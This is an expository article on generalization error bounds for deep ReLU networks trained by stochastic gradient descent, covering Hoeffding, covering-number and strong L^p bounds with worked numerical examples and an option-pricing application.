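# Generalization error bounds for deep neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

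## What a generalization bound claims

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how far a predictor's average error on new data can differ from its average error on its training data. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory, which is older than deep learning. Its basic inequality dates from 1963, and Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the groundwork for handling infinite families of predictors in 1971. Deep neural networks, which usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), are a hard case for the theory. A large network can fit its training data exactly and still predict well on new data, but the classical theorems, though correct, often give bounds for such networks that are too large to be useful.

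### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

The theory assumes an unknown probability distribution over pairs (X, Y) of an input and its label. The training set consists of n pairs drawn independently from this distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), and new examples come from the same distribution. The bounds depend on this assumption. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that prediction is impossible unless future observations are related to past ones. If a hospital trains a network on its own scans and a second hospital runs it on scans from different machines, these bounds do not apply.

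A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction. In classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; in regression it is the squared difference between prediction and label. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new example,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

and its empirical risk is its average loss on the n training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

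Under the 0–1 loss, the risk R(f) is the probability that f makes a mistake. Computing it requires knowing the data distribution, whereas the empirical risk R̂(f) takes one pass through the training data. The generalization gap is R(f) − R̂(f).

Most bounds guarantee that, for a small δ, R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. The term ε shrinks as n grows and increases with some measure of how rich the family of predictors is. Strong L^p bounds instead limit the average p-th power of the gap between R(f) and R̂(f).

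A small generalization gap does not mean that a predictor is good. A classifier that always gives the same answer will be wrong about equally often on training data and new data. The excess risk, R(f) − R\*, measures how good a predictor is, where R\* is the smallest risk that any predictor could have. R\* is above zero whenever the input does not fully determine the label. For the squared loss, the excess risk equals the expected squared distance between f(X) and the regression function, which is the average label given the input.

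### The network and one step of its training

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which takes the layer's input vector z to Az + b for a matrix A and a vector b. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, every layer but the last then replaces each negative entry of Az + b with zero. The entries of every layer's A and b are the network's parameters, written together as θ. A layer with p inputs and q outputs has q(p + 1) parameters.

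The running example is a regression network with 10 inputs, each between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of 100 units, and a single output clipped to [0,1]. The labels also lie in [0,1], so the squared loss does too. The three affine maps have 1,100, 10,100 and 101 parameters, for a total of 11,301, and every parameter must lie between −2 and 2.

| Quantity | Symbol | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | n | 60,000 |
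| Parameters | D | 11,301 |
| Input dimensions | d | 10 |
| Affine layers | L | 3 |
| Largest layer size | w | 100 |
| Limit on each parameter | B | 2 |

The clipped output and the box of allowed parameters follow two papers that bound the whole error of a trained network, *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2019) and *Overall error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Jentzen and Welti, 2020). The opening theorem of each paper requires a limit of at least 2.

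Training starts from random parameters θ₀. At step t, SGD draws a mini-batch of m training examples at random, computes how the average loss on those m examples changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the mini-batch, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters at θₜ₋₁, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Averaged over the random choice of batch, this step equals a step down the gradient of the full empirical risk, at a fraction of the cost. In the running example a batch of 100 makes each step 600 times cheaper than one that uses all the data. In practice, as Berner, Grohs and colleagues note in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, people usually pick the batches so that they cover the whole training set before any example comes round again.

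The SGD update can move θ outside the box, so Jentzen and Welti's procedure chooses the final parameters only from iterates that lie inside it.

### Where the overall error comes from

Training involves a family of networks, a finite sample that stands in for the distribution, and an algorithm that searches the family. Beck and colleagues match one source of error to each. Let f̂ be the trained network and f° the allowed network with the lowest risk. Adding and subtracting empirical risks splits the excess risk of f̂ exactly:

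R(f̂) − R\* = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f°)] + [R̂(f°) − R(f°)] + [R(f°) − R\*].

The bracket R(f°) − R\* is the approximation error, the part that even the best allowed network leaves over. R̂(f̂) − R̂(f°) is at most the optimisation error, the amount by which the empirical risk of f̂ exceeds the lowest value that any allowed network reaches. The remaining two brackets compare risk with empirical risk, once at f̂ and once at f°. Neither can exceed the worst-case gap, which is the largest absolute gap over all parameter settings the network may take. So

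excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × worst-case gap + optimisation error.

Berner and colleagues call the worst-case gap the generalization error, while Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, call it the statistical error. The factor 2 is partly a convenience, because the network f° depends on the distribution and not on the sample, which makes its gap far easier to control than that of f̂.

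A generalization bound limits the generalization gap, but not the approximation error or the optimisation error. The gap is treated separately because one can bound it without knowing anything about the target function. Bounding the approximation error requires assumptions about the target. Bousquet and colleagues point out that this error can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the family of functions grows, unless one assumes that the target has some regularity. The optimisation error is also difficult to bound, since the empirical risk of a network is not a convex function of its parameters, and in general nobody can guarantee that SGD finds the global minimum.

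Bounding the risk often requires no theory of approximation or optimisation error. Neither appears in the inequality R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + gap, because their effects are already included in R̂(f̂), which can be measured after training. If the running example ends with an empirical risk of 0.02 and a theorem limits its gap to 0.01, its risk is at most 0.03, however well or badly SGD performed. The optimisation error is then also at most 0.02, since a squared loss cannot be negative. Only a guarantee made before training, about how close the network will come to the best possible predictor, needs all three terms.

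### One fixed predictor: Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose someone fixes a predictor f before drawing the data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers with mean R(f), and R̂(f) is their average. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the chance that a sum of independent bounded variables strays far from its mean. For losses between 0 and 1 the two-sided form is

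P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the working version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

A trained classifier is tested on 10,000 examples that played no part in its training. With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/20,000 is 0.0136. The measured error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence. If the classifier gets 8% of the test examples wrong, its true error rate is between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, at the same confidence level.

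The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters or input dimensions, so it holds for a network with a trillion parameters exactly as it does for a coin flip. Certificates from held-out data use this property. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples, and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point would require about 1.8 million.

### Why the training data cannot serve as the test

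The same formula does not apply to the 60,000 training examples of the running example, where it would give a margin of 0.0055. The losses of f̂ on these examples are not independent draws with mean R(f̂), because SGD produced f̂ by reducing the losses on those same examples.

A toy example shows the size of the mistake. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label inputs by coin flips, so that each has a true error rate of 50%, and all are tested on the same 100 examples. Most will get about 50 wrong, but the best will typically get about 34 wrong, a gap of 16 points from its true error rate. For a single classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a gap of at most 13.6 points in at least 95% of samples of this size. The larger gap doesn't contradict the inequality, which allows each classifier a small set of samples on which the bound fails. These sets differ between classifiers,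 so picking the best score out of 1,000 tends to select a classifier for which the bound has failed.

Bousquet and colleagues give the extreme case of a predictor that returns the correct label on every training input and the wrong label everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, and its risk is 1 if no single input has positive probability. This example rules out any useful bound that holds for all predictors at once, even though no one expects SGD to find such a predictor. A theorem about trained networks therefore has to restrict the family of predictors, the algorithm or the distribution.

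### Uniform bounds

The classical way out is to bound the worst-case gap. A uniform bound holds for every parameter setting simultaneously, so it also holds for the one that training happens to pick, and it makes no difference how training picked it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the simplest case, a family of N predictors. The chance that Hoeffding's inequality fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the N separate chances. To keep that sum below δ, each predictor may fail with probability only δ/N, and the margin becomes

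√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

For the 1,000 coin-flippers, the margin is 23 points, which is more than enough to cover the lucky one. The margin depends on the number of candidates, N, only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand to a million would raise it by no more than 7 points.

A network's real-valued parameters have infinitely many possible settings, but a computer stores each parameter in finitely many bits, which makes the family of networks finite. Berner and colleagues mention this approach but dismiss it because the number of networks would be huge. In the running example, 32 bits for each of 11,301 parameters allow at most 2 to the power 361,632 networks. The logarithm of this number is about 250,700, which gives a margin of 1.45 for n = 60,000. This margin is uninformative because the risk and the empirical risk both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them cannot exceed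 1.

Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no better than what we know without any data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible loss. In practice, vacuity is a matter of degree. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would reduce the margin to 0.72, which is no longer vacuous but is still too large to be useful.

The running example is a mild case because it has more than five training examples per parameter. Modern networks are commonly over-parameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples, usually enough to fit the training data exactly. One network that Berner and colleagues discuss has about 1.6 million parameters and reaches zero empirical risk on 50,000 images. Counting its possible 32-bit settings in the same way gives a margin of nearly 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot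 exceed 1. Yet networks of this kind came close to the best test accuracy of their day.

Part of the excess comes from crude counting. Two settings that differ only in the last bit of one weight give almost the same predictions, but the sum over all N treats them as unrelated chances to fail. The covering number removes this overcounting by counting clusters of nearby settings. It is the fewest balls of a given radius needed to cover the set of allowed parameters. This count still includes every region of the box, even those that SGD would never enter. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) describes uniform bounds over the whole parameter space as vacuous for over-parameterised networks, and reviews recent work that recovers informative bounds by considering only the part of the space that training visits.

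## Probabilistic bounds from covering the parameter space

Counting the 32-bit settings of the running example gave a margin of 1.45, but that count is finite only because computers round numbers. A covering argument handles real-valued parameters directly. We choose a finite grid of settings in the box of allowed parameters, apply Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point, and use the continuity of the network to extend the bound to the settings in between. The resulting bound is probabilistic, meaning that it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Beck and colleagues prove such a bound, with every constant explicit, for the squared loss and networks with clipped outputs.

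### Hoeffding's inequality on a grid

Fix one parameter setting θ before drawing the data, and write R(θ) and R̂(θ) for the risk and empirical risk of its network. Let b be the largest value that the prediction error |f(x) − y| can take, so that squared losses lie between 0 and b². Hoeffding's inequality, rescaled to this range and applied with a threshold of ε/2, gives

P(|R̂(θ) − R(θ)| ≥ ε/2) ≤ 2·exp(−nε²/(2b⁴)).

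The aim is to rule out gaps of ε. The threshold at the grid points is ε/2 because the gap can be up to ε/2 larger at the settings between them.

In the running example the labels and the clipped outputs both lie in [0,1], so b = 1. Without clipping, the network outputs 880,402 when all 11,301 parameters are at their limit of 2 and all inputs are 1. Since b enters to the fourth power, the bound would require about 6 × 10²³ times as many examples with a b this large. Berner, Grohs and Jentzen (2018) also clip their networks in *Analysis of the Generalization Error*, and they show that a small ReLU network can compute the clipping function, so a clipped network is still a ReLU network.

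The grid points are N settings θ₁, …, θ_N. As with a finite family of predictors, we can use the union bound to add up their separate chances of failure. The union bound does not require the failures to be independent, which matters because all N empirical risks come from the same n examples. The chance that the gap reaches ε/2 at at least one grid point is therefore at most 2N·exp(−nε²/(2b⁴)).

### Between the grid points

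Suppose that shifting every parameter by at most t changes the network's prediction by at most Λt, whatever the input. Λ is then a Lipschitz constant of the network with respect to its parameters. For any two predictions p and q,

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)·[(p − y) + (q − y)],

and the square bracket is at most 2b in size, so the loss changes by at most 2bΛt. The empirical risk is an average of such losses and the risk is their expectation. Each of them also changes by at most 2bΛt, and the gap between them by at most 4bΛt.

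That change stays within ε/2 as long as t is no larger than r = ε/(8bΛ). If every setting in the box lies within r of some grid point, a gap of ε anywhere in the box implies a gap of at least ε/2 at the nearest grid point. Hence

P(worst-case gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2·N(r)·exp(−nε²/(2b⁴)), with r = ε/(8bΛ).

Here N(r) is the covering number of the box [−B, B]^D, and the distance between two settings is the largest difference in any single parameter. (The left-hand side makes sense only if the worst-case gap is a random variable, which is not automatic for a supremum over infinitely many settings. Beck and colleagues use continuity to reduce it to a supremum over countably many.)

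In this distance, a ball of radius r is a cube with sides of length 2r. The box has sides of length 2B, so cutting each side into B/r pieces, rounded up, covers the box with ⌈B/r⌉^D cubes. Berner, Grohs and Jentzen count the cubes in this way. Beck and colleagues use the larger estimate (4B/r)^D, which holds for balls in any norm, and for r below B they arrive at

P(worst-case gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2·(32bΛB/ε)^D·exp(−nε²/(2b⁴)).

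Pairing the same cover with inequalities for moments, instead of Hoeffding's inequality, leads to strong L^p bounds.

### How far a small shift can move the output

We still need to find Λ. Let a be the largest absolute value of any input coordinate, or 1 if that is larger, and let B be at least 1. Each output of an affine layer is a sum of at most w products of a weight and an input, plus one bias. If the layer's inputs are at most m in absolute value, with m at least 1, its outputs are at most (w+1)·B·m in absolute value. ReLU and clipping to [0,1] never increase the absolute value of a number or the distance between two numbers. The values inside the network therefore grow by a factor of at most (w+1)·B per layer.

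Shift every parameter by at most t. A layer's output then changes partly because its own parameters have moved, which contributes at most (w+1)·m·t. It also changes because earlier layers are now feeding it different inputs, and the layer multiplies that difference by at most wB. Consider the shift in one layer's parameters and follow it to the output. Every layer contributes a factor of at most w+1, and every layer except the shifted one contributes a factor of at most B. Adding up the effects of all L layers gives

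Λ = a·L·(w+1)^L·B^(L−1).

This constant comes from Beck and colleagues. It improves on an earlier estimate by Berner, Grohs and Jentzen, 2a·L²·w^L·B^(L−1), which is about six times larger for the running example.

For the running example, Λ is 3 · 101³ · 2², or about 12.4 million. Under this estimate, a shift of one ten-millionth in every parameter could move the prediction across its whole range from 0 to 1. Trained networks are probably far less sensitive, but Λ has to hold for every pair of settings in the box.

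### How many examples the bound requires

Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2b⁴/ε²)·[ln(2/δ) + D·ln(32bΛB/ε)].

For the running example with δ = 0.05, the requirement is as follows.

| Gap ε | Training examples required | Examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 463,000 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 million | 170 |
| 0.1 | 52 million | 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 billion | 500,000 |

The bound is vacuous below about 463,000 examples. The running example has 60,000, for which the smallest upper limit on the gap that the formula can guarantee is 2.71. For a gap of 0.1 or more, the formula gives an upper bound on the probability of roughly e^257,000, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

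The confidence level barely affects these numbers. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the term ln(2/δ) is 3.7, while the term with D is about 257,600. Lowering δ to one in a million raises the required 52 million examples by only about 2,200.

The Lipschitz constant also has little influence. Doubling Λ halves the grid spacing and multiplies the number of grid points by 2^D, but the failure probability at each point falls exponentially in n, so at ε = 0.1 about 1.6 million extra examples, or 3%, offset the new grid points. Even if Λ were 1 instead of 12.4 million, the formula would still require 14.6 million examples. The number of parameters is outside the logarithm, so n must grow roughly in proportion to D. Other classical measures of richness, such as the VC dimension, also grow with the number of parameters.

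Depth matters even though Λ appears inside a logarithm, because Λ grows exponentially with L and its logarithm therefore grows roughly linearly. If the running network had six affine layers instead of three, with all hidden layers still 100 units wide, it would have 41,601 parameters, 3.7 times as many. A gap of 0.1 would then require 328 million examples, 6.4 times as many.

The bound is always vacuous for an over-parameterised network. Even in the most favourable case, with b = 1 and ε at most 1, the logarithm is at least ln 32, so the formula requires at least seven examples per parameter.

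Part of the sample requirement comes from the proof's even split of ε between the grid points and the space around them, which isn't necessary. On a grid ten times finer, the gap changes by at most 5% of ε between a setting and its nearest grid point, leaving 95% for Hoeffding's inequality. With this split and the count ⌈B/r⌉^D, the number of examples needed to guarantee a gap of 0.1 drops from 52 million to about 15 million. For 60,000 examples, the guaranteed gap improves from 2.71 to 1.48, which is still vacuous.

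That figure is close to the 1.45 from counting 32-bit settings because the grid at this resolution has about 1.3 billion values per parameter, which is about what 30 bits can distinguish. With a Lipschitz constant of 12.4 million, the cover can merge very few neighbouring settings. The cover has the advantage of not depending on the computer's precision. Storing the parameters in 64 bits would raise the margin from bit-counting to about 2.04 but would not change the covering bound.

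### Option pricing in many dimensions

A bound that requires far more examples than parameters is most useful where examples are easy to generate. Berner, Grohs and Jentzen apply it to such a case, the Black–Scholes equation, a partial differential equation for the value of a financial option. Their results also cover the wider class of linear Kolmogorov equations, under conditions on the coefficients and the payoff.

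The value of an option on d assets is a function of their d current prices. A table of this function with ten prices per asset would need 10^d entries. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and standard numerical methods for the differential equations that govern option values have this problem. Simulation avoids it when only the value at a single starting point x is needed. By the Feynman–Kac formula, that value is the expected payoff E[φ(S_T)], where φ is the payoff function and S_T is the random vector of prices at the expiry time T after a start at x. Averaging simulated payoffs estimates this expectation. Berner, Grohs and Jentzen want the whole function on a cube of starting prices, and they knew of no earlier method that provably avoided the curse for that task.

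The option-pricing equation can be turned into a regression problem. The starting point X is uniformly distributed over the cube, and the label Y is the payoff at the end of one random price path simulated from X. Each label is very noisy, but the average label for a given starting point is exactly the option's value there. The regression function is therefore the solution of the equation, and a network's excess risk is its mean squared pricing error over the cube.

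Their first theorem concerns a European put option, which gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price p on a fixed date. The payoff is φ(x) = min(max(p − c·x, 0), p), where c·x is a weighted sum of the asset prices. The theorem guarantees a mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ C·d·ε⁻⁴·(1 + ln(d/(εδ))).

The network has three affine layers and at most C·d·ε⁻² parameters, each no larger than C·d^(3/2)·ε⁻¹ in absolute value. The constant C does not depend on d, ε or δ, but the theorem does not give its value, so the bound shows only how the number of examples required grows. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of assets doubles that number. Halving ε multiplies it by 16, and halving the root-mean-square error, which means quartering ε, multiplies it by 256.

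The exponents follow from the covering bound, which requires a number of samples proportional to D/ε², up to logarithms. Here D grows like d/ε², so the requirement grows like d/ε⁴. The constants also agree with those of Beck and colleagues. When labels and outputs lie between −p and p, the prediction error can reach b = 2p. The excess over the best allowed network can be twice the worst-case gap, so the gap must stay below ε/2. Substituting 2p for b and ε/2 for ε in exp(−nε²/(2b⁴)) gives exp(−nε²/(128p⁴)), the factor in the theorem of Berner, Grohs and Jentzen.

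Several assumptions keep the network small. The drift and diffusion coefficients, which set the average movement of the prices and the size of their random fluctuations, must be affine functions of the current prices, with a growth bound that does not depend on the dimension. For any fixed draw of the randomness, the final prices are then an affine function of the starting prices, which a network layer can compute exactly. A network can compute many such simulated paths in parallel, apply the payoff to each and average the results. The mean squared error of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of paths, whatever the dimension. The payoff must be bounded, and ReLU networks whose size and weights grow only polynomially in d and 1/ε must be able to approximate it. The put payoff meets this condition because it consists of a maximum, a minimum and a linear map. The results also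 extend to capped call and put options on baskets of assets, and to calls on the maximum or minimum of several assets.

Berner, Grohs and Jentzen prove that, for regression problems with bounded labels, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension d if clipped ReLU networks of polynomial size can approximate the regression function. The limit B on the weights may even grow exponentially with d, because the logarithm of the covering number depends on B only through log B. The condition on network size is harder to satisfy. For targets known only to be Lipschitz, the overall error theorem of Beck and colleagues uses networks whose width grows exponentially with d.

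The choice of problem also removes difficulties that Berner, Grohs and Jentzen see in applying learning theory to ordinary data. It is hard to verify that real examples are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution is usually unknown, so nobody can check in advance that the target is regular enough, and an average error over unknown inputs is hard to interpret. Here a simulator generates the examples, the inputs are uniform on a known cube, and the equation determines the target. The simulator can also produce as many examples as the bound requires, whereas a real dataset has a fixed size. In the put-option theorem, the required number of examples is more than 1/ε² times the limit on the number of parameters.

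The theorem applies to the network with the lowest empirical risk in the whole box, so any optimisation error adds to the guaranteed error. Berner, Grohs and Jentzen do not analyse how to find this network. They describe the theory of SGD on such problems as open, and note that existing results tend to need very strong assumptions, such as convexity, near-linearity or extreme over-parameterisation.

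## Strong L^p bounds on the worst-case gap

With 52 million training examples, the covering bound keeps the worst-case gap of the running example below 0.1 in at least 95% of draws of the data. It puts no limit on the gap in the other 5%. A strong L^p bound limits an average over all draws, including the bad ones. Let G be the worst-case gap, which is random because it depends on the training data. Its L^p norm is

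‖G‖_p = (E[G^p])^(1/p),

where E averages over training sets. For p = 1 this is the mean gap, and for p = 2 it is the root mean square. The larger p is, the more weight the norm gives to rare draws with a large gap, so ‖G‖_p never decreases as p grows.

### Two uses of L^p

The same notation also describes the distance between two functions. The L^p distance between a trained network f̂ and the regression function f\* is the p-th root of the average of |f̂(X) − f\*(X)|^p over new inputs X, with the network held fixed. Jentzen and Welti's main theorem uses both kinds of average. The L² distance between f̂ and f\* over inputs is random because it depends on the training data and the random initial parameters, and the theorem bounds the L^p norm of this distance over that randomness. "Strong" refers to this outer average, in contrast to convergence in probability.

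Suppose every training run produces a network that is off by 1 on 1% of the inputs and exact elsewhere. The L² distance over inputs is then 0.1 in every run, so its strong L^p norm is 0.1 for every p. Suppose instead that 1% of the runs produce a network that is off by 1 everywhere, and the other runs produce an exact network. The strong norm is again 0.1 for p = 2, but 0.63 for p = 10.

For the worst-case gap, the outer average runs over the training data alone, because G does not depend on which parameters SGD picks.

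### The Monte Carlo estimate for one fixed predictor

The proof starts with an average of independent random numbers X₁, …, Xₙ. For p of at least 2,

‖(1/n)·Σ(Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])‖_p ≤ (2√(p−1)/√n) · maxᵢ ‖Xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]‖_p.

The factor 2√(p−1) comes from comparing the sum with one in which every term has a random sign, plus or minus with equal probability. Introducing the signs lowers the L^p norm by a factor of at most 2. By the Kahane–Khintchine inequality, the L^p norm of the randomly signed sum is at most √(p−1) times its L² norm. Because the cross terms average to zero, the L² norm of a sum of n such terms grows like √n, and dividing by n gives the rate 1/√n.

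Squared losses between 0 and b² differ from their mean by at most b². For one parameter setting θ fixed before the data are drawn, the estimate therefore gives

‖R̂(θ) − R(θ)‖_p ≤ 2b²√(p−1)/√n.

In the running example, where b = 1 and n = 60,000, this bound is 0.0082 for p = 2. The true value is at most a quarter of that, 0.0020. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger, 2023) proves the case p = 2 with a factor of 1 in place of 2, and the standard deviation of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2, which halves the bound again.

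The Monte Carlo estimate is more general than Hoeffding's inequality because the Xᵢ only need finite p-th moments and don't have to be bounded.

### Bringing the supremum inside the expectation

So far the bound covers each parameter setting separately, so it limits only the largest L^p norm of the gap across settings. To bound the trained network's gap, we need the L^p norm of the largest gap, which means taking the maximum over settings within each draw of the data and then averaging over draws.

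For finitely many random numbers Z₁, …, Z_N, the p-th power of the largest absolute value is at most the sum of all the p-th powers. Taking expectations and then the p-th root gives

‖max |Zᵢ|‖_p ≤ N^(1/p) · max ‖Zᵢ‖_p.

This inequality plays the same role as the union bound does for probabilities, and it does not require independence either. Taking the maximum introduces the factor N^(1/p), which falls as p grows. The Monte Carlo estimate grows like √(p−1), so the exponent p has to balance the two.

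For the 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers tested on 100 examples, each loss differs from its mean by exactly 1/2, so the L^p norm of each classifier's gap is at most √(p−1)/10.

| Exponent p | Price 1,000^(1/p) | Bound on the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 3.98 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 1.64 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The best exponent is close to 2·ln N, which is 13.8 here. With p = 2·ln N, the factor N^(1/p) equals √e, or about 1.65, for any N. The resulting bound of 0.59 is well above the largest gap among the classifiers, which is typically 0.16, and above the bound of 0.23 that Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give at 95% confidence.

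A network has infinitely many settings, so the argument again covers the box of allowed parameters with N(r) balls of radius r. Between a setting and the nearest centre, the gap changes by at most 4bΛr, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network with respect to its parameters. Hence

‖G‖_p ≤ N(r)^(1/p) · [4bΛr + 2b²√(p−1)/√n].

Jentzen and Welti choose the radius so that the first term in the bracket is c times the second, for a positive number c that remains free. This requires r = c·b√(p−1)/(2Λ√n), and the bracket becomes 2(1+c)b²√(p−1)/√n. The radius shrinks as the number of examples grows, whereas in the probabilistic bound it depended on the gap ε to be ruled out.

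### Raising the exponent to the order of D

The covering number of the box is at most κ^D, with κ = 4BΛ√n/(cb). For the running example and c = 1/2, κ is about 48 billion. If we set p = 2 to bound the root mean square of the gap directly, the bound includes a factor of κ^(D/2), which is roughly e^139,000.

The way out is to bound a much higher moment than the one we want. Since ‖G‖_p never decreases with p, any bound on ‖G‖_q with q ≥ p is also a bound on ‖G‖_p. Choose q = 2D·ln κ. The price is then

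κ^(D/q) = κ^(1/(2·ln κ)) = √e,

which no longer depends on the number of parameters. What remains is the factor √(q−1) from the Monte Carlo estimate, which is at most √(2D·ln κ). A cost that was exponential in D has become a cost of order √D, up to the logarithm. The result is Proposition 4.14 of Jentzen and Welti, which holds for every p > 0 and every c > 0 (stated here for κ > 1):

‖G‖_p ≤ 2(1+c)b² · √(e·max{1, p, 2D·ln κ}/n).

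In the running example with c = 1/2, the exponent q is about 556,000, so the proof bounds the average gap using the gap's 556,000th moment. The right-hand side is the same for all p up to q, so the mean, the root mean square and the thousandth moment all get the same bound. This bound is 15.1 for n = 60,000. The best choice of c, about 0.02, lowers it to 10.9.

### The bound for clipped ReLU networks

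Corollary 4.15 puts the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network into this proposition and simplifies the result. Suppose that

- every input coordinate lies between −a and a, with a ≥ 1;
- the labels and the clipped outputs lie between u and v, with v − u ≥ 1;
- every parameter lies between −B and B, with B ≥ 1.

For a network with L affine layers and a largest layer size of w, trained on n independent examples, the corollary guarantees for every p > 0 that

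‖G‖_p ≤ 9(v−u)²·L(w+1)·√max{p, ln(4(na)^(1/L)(w+1)B)} / √n.

In the running example, a = 1, u = 0, v = 1, L = 3, w = 100 and B = 2. The factor 9·L(w+1) is 2,727. The logarithm is 10.4, so the square root in the numerator is 3.22 for every p up to 10. Multiplying these two factors and dividing by √60,000 ≈ 245 gives an upper limit of 35.8 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Jentzen and Welti also give a simpler version with the numerator 9(v−u)²·L(w+1)²·max{p, ln(3naB)}, which gives a bound of about 14,400 here.

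The table compares the strong bounds with the probabilistic bound of Beck and colleagues. The values for the strong bounds hold for every p up to 10.

| Bound for the running example | Value at n = 60,000 | Examples for a value of 1 | Examples for a value of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, δ = 0.05 | 2.71 | 463,000 | 52 million |
| Proposition 4.14, best c | 10.9 | 7.7 million | 830 million |
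| Proposition 4.14, c = 1/2 | 15.1 | 15 million | 1.6 billion |
| Corollary 4.15 | 35.8 | 95 million | 10.7 billion |

The corollary uses c = 1/2, so the last two rows differ only by the simplification. For a value of 0.1, the simplified formula requires 6.5 times as many examples. A factor of 2.7 comes from replacing the number of parameters, 11,301, with the upper estimate L(w+1)², which is 30,603. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from rounding up the logarithm and the constant e.

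The bound falls like 1/√n, up to a logarithm, and grows roughly in proportion to the width and the depth. Jentzen and Welti call this dependence on the architecture very moderate. It is moderate compared with the covering number, but a network twice as wide still needs about four times as many examples to keep the same bound. Doubling the width of the hidden layers also roughly quadruples the number of parameters D, so the number of examples needed still grows roughly in proportion to D as the width increases, as it does for the probabilistic bound.

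The corollary also gives no non-trivial bound for over-parameterised networks. Its value is below the trivial limit (v−u)² only if n exceeds 81·L²(w+1)² times the logarithm. Since the logarithm is at least ln 8 and the number of parameters D is at most L(w+1)², a non-trivial bound requires more than 168·L examples per parameter.

The later paper *Error analysis for deep neural network approximations of parametric hyperbolic conservation laws* (2022) adapts the corollary to bound the generalization gap of clipped ReLU networks that approximate solutions of conservation laws, the differential equations for quantities such as mass and momentum.

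### From tail bounds to moments

The table might suggest that averages over all draws are inherently expensive to control. They are not, and the conversion from tail probabilities to moments shows where the extra examples come from. For any random number G that cannot be negative,

E[G^p] = ∫₀^∞ p·t^(p−1)·P(G ≥ t) dt.

An upper bound on P(G ≥ t) for every t therefore bounds every moment. For one fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability by 2·exp(−2nt²). The integral for p = 2 is then 1/n, so the L² norm is at most 1/√n, half the Monte Carlo estimate.

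The difference grows with p. When p is large, integrating Hoeffding's bound gives a norm of about √(p/(4en)), while the Monte Carlo estimate gives about 2√(p/n), which is 4√e, or about 6.6, times as large. The random signs contribute a factor of 2. Another factor of 2 arises because the proof bounds each loss's deviation from its mean by the full range, when half the range would be enough. The last factor, √e, arises because the proof uses √(p−1) where √(p/e) would be enough for large p.

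Since the bounds fall like 1/√n, a bound 6.6 times as large requires about 43 times as many examples to guarantee the same gap. This explains most of the difference between the two methods. For a gap of 0.1, the probabilistic bound needed about 15 million examples on a finer grid, and Proposition 4.14 with the best c needs 830 million, about 55 times as many. Most of the remaining difference comes from a cruder count of the balls in the cover.

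For a bounded loss there is an even simpler conversion. If G is at most ε except with probability δ, and never exceeds b², then

E[G^p] ≤ ε^p + δ·b^(2p).

In the running example, the probabilistic bound needs 52 million examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. About 5,000 more reduce δ to 10⁻¹². With b = 1, the root mean square of the gap is then at most 0.1 to within rounding, and ‖G‖₁₀ is at most 0.1001. Corollary 4.15 gives 1.34 for the same number of examples. For clipped networks, then, converting the probabilistic bound gives a better strong bound than the direct proof does.

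### From moments to tail bounds

Markov's inequality gives the conversion in the other direction. It bounds the probability that G reaches t by E[G^p]/t^p. Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ δ^(−1/p) · ‖G‖_p.

If only the mean is known, p is 1 and the factor is 1/δ, so a guarantee at 99% confidence is 100 times the mean. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, describe this problem for an older result that controls the excess risk only in expectation. Higher moments reduce the factor quickly. With p = ln(1/δ), it equals e for every δ, and

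G ≤ e · ‖G‖_p with probability at least 1 − δ.

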